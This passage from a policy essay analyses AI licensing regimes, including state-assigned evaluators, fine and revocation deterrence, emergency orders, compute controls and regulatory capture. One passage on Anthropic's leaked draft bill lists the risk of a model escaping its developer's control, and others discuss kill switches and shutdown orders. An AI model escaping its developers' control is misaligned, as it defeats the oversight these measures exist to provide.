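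Khan is right that government assessors would be more independent of developers, but it is less clear that they would be independent of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could press them to hurry if it wanted an American model out before a Chinese one, or to find fault if it was quarrelling with a developer. OpenAI's blueprint argues for several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". That argument suits OpenAI, but it has some force here, because a president would find it harder to pressure several assessors than one office in Commerce.

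### AB 1 and evaluators whom the state assigns

California may try a combination, with the state choosing outside auditors. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would put evaluators inside large frontier developers. The state would assign them, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, calls them third-party auditors, which suggests they would not be state employees.

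Bauer-Kahan says the bill is needed because SB 53 leaves the public dependent on what companies volunteer. Her office argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the break-in at Hugging Face, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require reports within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. An evaluator already on site might hear about an incident sooner, and could tell the state if the company's report left something out. The Office of Emergency Services could then issue an emergency order.

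If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not choose their own, just as audited firms could not in the Gujarat experiment. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan doesn't say who would pay the evaluators. If each developer negotiated a fee with its evaluator, it would regain some of its lost influence. A flat fee paid through a state fund would avoid this.

| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the findings | What a bad finding can lead to |
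|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | Fines or closure on paper, but officials distrusted the audits and rarely used them |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | The plant and the regulator | The same penalties, based on more accurate reports |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | Whatever its board decides |
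| FRONTIER Act (July), verification organisations | Apparently the company, from a licensed list | Presumably the company | The Commerce Secretary, if danger is imminent | An emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government | Presumably the federal government | The federal government | A block on the model |
| AB 1 | The state | Not stated by the sponsor | Presumably the state | An emergency order |

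AB 1 would also need more evaluators than Khan's argument assumes. Its strictest duties apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and Mowshowitz notes that it lowers the threshold for covered models from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations. More than five companies could easily qualify. According to Newsweek, the draft federal law that might override SB 27 could also conflict with AB 1's testing rules.

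Other governments would be looking for the same people. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models. The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. De Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, reports that California has passed a certification scheme for AI auditors, but its register doesn't have to be fully running until 1 January 2029. The companies in the White House accord have to hire their auditors two years before the register's deadline.

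Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, and an AI authority could move its evaluators between developers in the same way, with strict rules about what they may repeat. This would also help the authority judge priorities, because an evaluator who has seen three companies handle a failed test in the week before a launch can probably tell whether one company's managers were unusually careless, which is hard to tell after watching only that company.

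## Refusal, fines and revocation

If an evaluator reports that a developer released a model before its own safety tests had finished, the authority has to respond in a way that deters the developer and its rivals from doing this in future.

The licensing authority could attach conditions to the licence, such as a second round of tests before every release. It could appoint an outside monitor who works inside the company and reports to the authority, as Victoria did with Crown Resorts. It could also fine the company or suspend its licence for some months. If a model seemed dangerous enough, the authority could order it offline the same day and determine later who was to blame. Revocation ends the business permanently. Refusing a licence is easier than revoking one, because a company that hasn't opened yet has no customers who would lose service.

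### How big a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Let G be a company's gain from a breach, p the chance that the authority detects and proves it, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money won't commit the breach if

p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a company gains $2 billion by releasing a model early, in breach of its license, and the authority catches 20 percent of such breaches. The penalty then has to be at least $10 billion to cancel the expected gain. A fine equal to the gain would leave the company $1.6 billion ahead on average.

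If the condition holds for every breach, the authority does not need to know a company's priorities, because even a profit-first company will behave like a careful one, at least where a rule applies.

But a fine of $10 billion is hard to impose. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a forfeiture that was grossly out of proportion to the offence. The oil company BP agreed in 2015 to pay $20.8 billion over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. A court might reject a $10 billion fine for unfinished tests that hurt nobody. Some companies also couldn't pay. If a developer has $40 billion in assets, no fine can deter a breach worth $2 billion to it unless the chance of detection is at least 5 percent.

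Raising p, the probability of detection, is usually easier than raising the fine. If on-site evaluators caught 80 percent of early releases, a penalty of $2.5 billion would be enough to deter them. Spending on inspection therefore lets the authority use smaller fines that a court might accept.

Another problem with fines is that shareholders pay them, while the few executives who decide to launch may have sold their shares by the time a court rules. Personal penalties, such as a ban from senior posts, avoid this problem. Regulators can only impose them if they can identify who was responsible, which is another reason to require an executive to sign each release decision.

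### The fines in the laws and bills

California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*. Both laws apply these caps to a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which would include skipping tests it promised there.

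Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act. The Act's higher cap of 7 percent, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, is for prohibited uses of AI, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that neglected its safety duties.

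Two federal bills from July 2026 would impose daily fines. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) caps fines at $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order. The other bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Its maximum fines would be $2 million a day for breaking that requirement and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

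The table applies each cap to a single 90-day breach with the same 20 percent chance of detection. For the EU, it assumes a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Fine after 90 days | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | $3 million | $600,000 |
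| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July), most breaches | $1 million a day | $90 million | $18 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July), defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $900 million | $180 million |
| Kill switch bill, no switch | $2 million a day | $180 million | $36 million |
| Kill switch bill, defying a shutdown order | $20 million a day | $1.8 billion | $360 million |

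None of them comes near $2 billion. The table understates the chance of catching a company that defies an order, since one that kept a banned model on sale would almost certainly be caught, but even with certain detection the largest of these fines is smaller than the gain. A prosecutor in California could try to count each false statement or missing report as a separate violation, but would need 10,000 violations to reach $10 billion. The EU's cap of 3 percent of annual revenue could reach that amount for one company, Google's parent Alphabet. Its revenue is more than $350 billion, so the cap would be over $10 billion if the Commission may count the whole group.

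Earlier versions of the American state laws set higher fines. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. New York cut its caps from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the resulting stakes "modest" and reports that the governor had pressed for much lower penalties. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million, still too little to deter the early release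 in the example but at least a hundred times the present cap.

Small fines can be defended because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish information, and a company gains little by publishing a report late. A finding that it broke the law would also harm it beyond the fine, because customers would ask questions and people suing it would quote the finding. This harm is hard to predict, and it is probably smallest for a company whose customers have no better alternative.

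### Orders to stop

Unlike a fine, an emergency order removes the danger directly. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and could end sooner if the developer asked for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

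To make orders harder to evade, the bill would also apply them to modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, so executives would face a penalty that their company could not take on for them.

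In return, developers can request a hearing at which the Secretary must prove the case, and the order must state what would end it. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out using export controls for this purpose.

However, an emergency order is a poor punishment. The Secretary has to lift it once the model no longer poses an imminent risk, even if the developer had hidden the problem for months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a great deal but "only act on large events". A company that routinely cut its tests short, without ever getting close to a disaster, would face the daily fines but no emergency order.

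The bill doesn't provide for revoking a developer's licence either, because it licenses only the organisations that verify developers. It lists findings that would oblige the government to revoke a verifier's licence. A large developer only has to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a fee. The penalty for operating without filing the statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a very small sum for a frontier developer.

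Other proposals also restrict only individual models. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would let a company challenge a block in federal court, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. In Europe, *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The maximum fine for ignoring a withdrawal request would again be 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, so a company could weigh the fine against the model's earnings.

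### Whether the authority would really revoke a licence

Revocation is a much larger threat than any of these fines. It deters only if the company believes that the authority would go through with it. Let r be the chance of revocation once the authority has proved a breach, and L what the company would lose. The condition becomes

p × r × L ≥ G.

If the licence is worth $300 billion and p is still 20 percent, r has to be at least 3.3 percent to deter a $2 billion breach. Revoking one licence for every thirty proven breaches would be enough. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of licensing, because the threat of revocation doesn't have to be very credible when the loss is so large.

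But with about five frontier developers, r could easily be lower than that, and companies would know it. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money through it. The bank could have lost its American charter if convicted. US prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion and an outside monitor, and a congressional staff report later found that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared that prosecution would harm the financial system.

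A frontier developer can become hard to close in much the same way. If the armed forces or the tax office run on its models, closing it would switch off the government's own systems. Business customers would object too, particularly those that had built a product around one model and would need months to rebuild it. Investors would lose most of their money, including people's pensions once the company is listed on the stock market. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, although officials may have lifted them because they had got what they wanted.

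Politics also makes r vary between companies. An administration might eagerly revoke the licence of a developer it was quarrelling with and find reasons to spare one it relied on. The favoured company would then have little reason to fear revocation, however badly it behaved.

Revocation also does not deter every company equally. L, the amount a company expects to earn from its licence, may be very little for a developer that is running out of money. If such a developer will fail within a year unless it launches first, it has the strongest reason to skip its tests and little to lose by taking the risk.

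Regulators sometimes shut a large operation because of how its staff behave. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to close after operators were caught sleeping on duty, and it stayed closed for about two years. Customers still had electricity because other power stations could supply it. An AI authority could make its threats of closure more believable by ensuring that customers would have alternatives. Large American banks must file plans for how they could fail without causing other firms to fail. The authority could similarly require developers to show how their customers would move to another supplier, and government departments could avoid depending on a single model.

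Congress could also make licences expire every few years unless the authority renews them. Officials who were afraid to act could then no longer keep a licence in force by doing nothing.

### Sanctions that officials would use

A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if officials are much more willing to use it. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve capped the bank at its existing size until it improved its management. Customers kept their accounts and the branches stayed open, so the Federal Reserve faced little pressure to lift the cap, which lasted more than seven years.

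For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is a bar on releasing its next model. Current customers would keep what they had, but the company's rivals would move ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year bar would cost a developer $15 billion and that officials would impose it in nine out of ten proven cases. With 20 percent detection, the expected loss is $2.7 billion, which is enough to deter the $2 billion breach. If officials would revoke a $300 billion licence in only one proven case out of a hundred, the expected loss at the same detection rate is $600 million.

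The bar would also have to cover use inside the company. Otherwise the developer could use the new model for its research for a year and then release an even better one. Officials would also need to define what counts as a new model, since a developer could release its next model as a series of updates to the last. The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified and derived models would be a reasonable place to start.

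Barring a company's next model would not address a danger in its current one. To do that, officials could restrict a single feature, such as the model's ability to run code on other computers, or limit it to approved customers. They could reserve full suspension for cases where such limits fail. A company that knew the order of these sanctions might believe even the threat of suspension, because the authority would have carried out each earlier threat.

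### Developers that ignore the licence

All of this assumes that the developer has a licence, or at least wants one. Kapoor and Narayanan challenged that assumption in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), arguing that malicious developers would train their models without permission. To find them, the government would have to watch data centres and investigate anyone who used a lot of computing power. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch smaller users, with more intrusive powers, and get other countries to do the same.

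Their evidence was that training costs fall quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. Training Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, took 384 chips 60 days, or about 550,000 chip-hours. That would have cost $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they found and $2.3 million at the highest. They estimated the cost at under $1 million because large customers pay less. The necessary knowledge was also widespread, because several groups had published their code and methods.

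OpenAI and others had suggested licensing only the largest training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that this might be more feasible, but thought it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer chose to comply. Even then, they thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years", after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

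Events since then have mostly supported them on cost. Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests, cost $5.6 million. This figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, but someone who copied the published method could skip much of that work.

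DeepSeek also let anyone download the model's weights. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind the best American ones. An authority in Washington can't refuse their makers permission to train in China. It also can't withdraw a model after release, because thousands of people have already copied the weights and a kill switch works only on computers that the developer controls. A licence could still stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights. The authority therefore has to act before a downloadable model is released, which is an argument for licences over fines.

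This makes the objection stronger in one respect than it was in 2023. If foreign developers are only months behind, a licence that holds back a dangerous ability at home may delay its spread by only months. A suspension could even make things worse if customers moved from a careful but unlucky American company to a foreign model that no authority had examined.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a delay of a few months is sometimes useful. If a new model can find flaws in most of the world's software, six months gives the software's owners a chance to repair it before criminals have the same tool. The delay helps much less where there is no defence to prepare. Licensing may also lengthen the delay, because developers that are behind can train their models on the answers of better ones only after those are released.

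Controls on computing power are a more direct response. Older models are easy to copy because training them is now cheap, but the newest ones still need enormous data centres. The 384 chips used to train Falcon, working at 40 percent of their maximum speed, would need about 66 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 begins to apply. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 100,000 of them. That many chips, and the power supply they need, would be difficult to hide. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The government could therefore forbid chip sellers and cloud companies from supplying a large training run unless the customer had a licence.

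These controls get weaker with time. China is developing its own chips, smugglers sell American ones, and chip companies lobby for exceptions. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers there. Controls on computing power also miss any dangerous model small enough to train on a few hundred chips.

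A country can also make access to its own market conditional on a licence. The EU's AI Act already applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. An American law could forbid cloud companies from hosting unlicensed models and other companies from building products on them. Such a law would affect ordinary businesses a good deal. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025, for example, that the company relied heavily on a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba for customer service. A large public company like Airbnb would obey a ban, but a criminal with a downloaded copy of a model would not. Rules on market access would therefore do more to protect licensed developers from being undercut by careless rivals than to protect the public from deliberate misuse. They would still be useful against a profit-first company, because it wants paying customers and can't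 get many of them in secret.

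## How incumbents could shape the criteria

If the law keeps unlicensed models off the market, a licence becomes more valuable, and the companies that hold one have a reason to influence who else can get it. These incumbents also know more about frontier AI than anyone in government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator favours the interests of the companies it regulates over the public's, because they influence it or because it shares their outlook.

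### Why a company might ask for rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and usually get it on their own terms. He thought any industry with enough political power would use the state to keep newcomers out. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air routes between American cities and had not let a new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

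Stigler argued that industries win favorable rules because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule adds $10 a year to the bills of 100 million people, and five companies share the money equally. Each company gains $200 million a year, so it has reason to spend heavily on lobbying, while few customers would spend an afternoon fighting a $10 charge. Politicians go along because the industry can offer them votes and campaign money.

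A company can gain from a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm gains if a rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. In the usual example, large American coal mines allegedly agreed with the miners' union in the 1950s on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines had more machines and needed fewer workers per ton, so the wages raised their costs less than those of small mines.

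In AI, a compliance cost that is about the same for every developer could have this effect. Suppose a licence costs each company $50 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, and 10 percent for one with $500 million. If the larger company makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it recovers the $50 million by keeping $125 million of sales that a rival would otherwise take. Those sales are only 0.25 percent of its revenue. Delay also hurts small companies more. A start-up that spends $100 million a month would spend $300 million during a three-month review, when it may have nothing else to sell.

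Compliance can be a smaller barrier than this arithmetic implies. If a developer spends $1 billion on one training run, a $50 million compliance bill adds only 5 percent to the cost. For most would-be rivals, the price of computing power is a much bigger obstacle.

In an essay on the 2008 financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak described a less deliberate kind of capture, which he called cultural capture. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Before the crisis, many officials shared bankers' faith in new financial products without needing to be bribed. An AI official who had worked at a frontier developer might likewise assume that careful testing means testing the way her old employer did.

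### When influence counts as capture

Kwak's essay appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who think people diagnose capture too easily. Under their test, an accuser has to say what the public interest requires, show that a rule or its enforcement moved away from this towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately helped to cause the shift. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the industry has made the regulation worse but the public still gains from having it.

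If a licensing authority copies one developer's security rules word for word, that developer benefits because it already complies. But this isn't capture if the rules are also the best available protection against theft. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter for the same point that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove capture.

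By this standard, some published counts of capture are too broad. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms. One of its two most common categories covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, but a company can break a privacy law without influencing the people who enforce it.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of regulatory capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, extracting the evidence each comment cited. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But anyone can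 read a public comment, so a company would probably make embarrassing requests in private.

### Seventeen interviews about lobbying

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts who had seen more of how companies influence policy in private. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

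The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding researchers and shaping what they study | 10 |
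| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture: sponsored articles and events, ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: burying officials in material | 1 |

Most of the experts who discussed captured rules feared that the rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three talked about companies using policy to hold back competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that barriers to entry meant little when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers weren't yet trying to build such barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

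The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what experts had noticed, not how well each method worked. The study is also nearly three years old. In early 2024 there was no American licence to fight over, and the leading developers had far less revenue to protect. The argument that these developers had no commercial success to defend no longer holds.

### Routes into a fitness test

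Incumbents would gain most from controlling how a fitness test defines safety. A developer that runs its models on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that lets people download its models can't. Requiring monitoring would therefore favour the first developer, and requiring that outsiders be able to study the model would favour the second, regardless of which cared more about safety.

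The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new costs and forces competitors to match them. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A company might say this whether it wanted to burden its rivals or sincerely thought its precautions were necessary.

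Incumbents can also shape the criteria by getting involved early. A European think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a proposal may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like. According to Khan, OpenAI published its June blueprint the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

An authority also needs tests, and will probably borrow the benchmarks that developers already use. A developer that designed a benchmark knows its weak points and may have spent a year improving its models' scores on it. Officials would find it hard to argue with that developer about the benchmark. The former staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics far better and can always produce more.

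Academics could design the tests instead, but many of them have ties to the industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Their criticism may still be sound, but an authority that insisted on experts with no industry ties would have few to choose from.

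Companies can also shape the rules by arguing for thresholds that catch a rival or exempt themselves. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act set its limits by revenue alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a lab with plenty of investors but no sales could then have trained frontier models without any obligations under the act. The July bill instead imposes reporting duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for larger developers. Wei and colleagues heard that companies had tried to raise Europe's computing threshold for advanced models so that fewer models would count.

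A company can also influence the people who apply the test. An expert at an American think tank predicted that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Such job changes are a bigger worry under a fitness test than under a purely technical standard, because an official may have to judge the honesty of a chief executive she hopes to work for.

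Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. The former staffer thought that extra expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. The experts may have weakened a good rule or prevented a foolish one, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### Campaign money

The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, with money going to both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as a private individual. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend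 about $65 million on state elections through its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Stigler would have expected companies to pay for rules that keep competitors out. These figures show more money going to opponents of strict rules, which fits what the experts told Wei and colleagues two years earlier. The spending doesn't show what donors gained, since they often support politicians who already agree with them. But it could hinder a fitness test even without changing any votes, if a senator considering sponsoring one saw what happened to Bores and decided not to.

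### Boeing's certifiers

Capture can also happen after the rules are written, when a regulator lacks the staff to apply them. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their employers' designs. From 2009, Boeing itself chose which of its employees did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't learn about the change. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator time, so it had a commercial reason to keep the software out of pilots' training. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

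In 2020, investigators for a House of Representatives committee reported that 39 percent of the certifying employees who answered a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. They also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the deception alone would be fraud, not capture, because a company can lie to an independent regulator. The decisions to overrule engineers are much better evidence of capture, because in those cases FAA staff had identified a problem, Boeing had objected, and the agency's managers had sided with Boeing.

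An AI authority with too few evaluators might also rely on a developer's own safety team. The company would then employ the testers, choose many of the tests and report the results as evidence that it puts safety before profit. Anyone on that team who felt pressure to approve a release would be in the position those Boeing employees described.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

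Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Many of the critics compared the draft with the July FRONTIER Act.

| | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that the government licenses | Evaluators who certify themselves |
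| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger rules would require another act of Congress.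 Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

Anthropic defended the substance of the bill, which a spokesperson said contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He wanted courts involved because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised to rewrite the section on state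 laws.

Cimino had a point about the thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the American bills it compared defined catastrophe by similar numbers, more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But a definition used to determine when a company has to file a report isn't necessarily suitable for determining when a government may act. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so under these thresholds a model that seemed likely to cause only a similar break-in could stay in use.

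Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the answer on courts. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI disasters could be irreversible. He also objects that the government would probably have to make its case using information from an evaluator the developer had picked.

On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he hadn't read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he thought his team had gone beyond its task and written too broadly about state laws, but that Anthropic's position on regulation was unchanged. It is odd that a chief executive who has called for strict federal rules hadn't read the ones his company was proposing. An authority judging Anthropic's priorities could reasonably ask who had approved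 them.

Congress hasn't passed the draft, so it isn't a completed case of capture. It is closer to what most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared, a company using its expertise to get a weak rule. It doesn't look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because cheap evaluators who certify themselves would make compliance easier for small developers. Hashim reads it as the work of a company seeking protection after the executive branch had targeted it. A careful company might also want a judge between itself and officials who had recently taken two of its products off the market, but that wouldn't explain why the evaluators needed no licence.

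Anthropic's views can evidently affect whether a bill advances. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report from October that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on AI risks on hold. The report doesn't state whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, which would matter a great deal under Carpenter and Moss's test.

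### The case for taking support at face value

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But the rules that Anthropic has supported apply to Anthropic itself. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would fall on roughly five companies. Most start-ups would be exempt from these duties, so neither measure is likely to have been written to crush them.

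Other large companies have also fought such rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024, although Altman had recommended licensing to the Senate a year earlier. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), Anthropic supported SB 53, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. If strict rules mainly benefited incumbents, more incumbents would presumably want them. The late changes to SB 53 also weakened it. For example, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and let developers withhold their risk assessments of internal models from the public.

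Accusing others of capture can also serve a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations and cite Laura Adler's research on taxis in Boston, where claims of capture helped justify deregulating ride-hailing. An AI company that wants no rules has an incentive to describe all rules as capture by its competitors.

These points don't settle the matter. Salop and Scheffman showed that a company may support a rule that binds it if the rule hurts its rivals more. Large and small mines also took opposite sides in the coal example, so a divided industry doesn't prove that the supporters are sincere. An exemption for small companies doesn't protect the challengers an incumbent fears most. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up with $500 million in revenue, but WIRED wrote that a few promising ones might get there,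 because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars.

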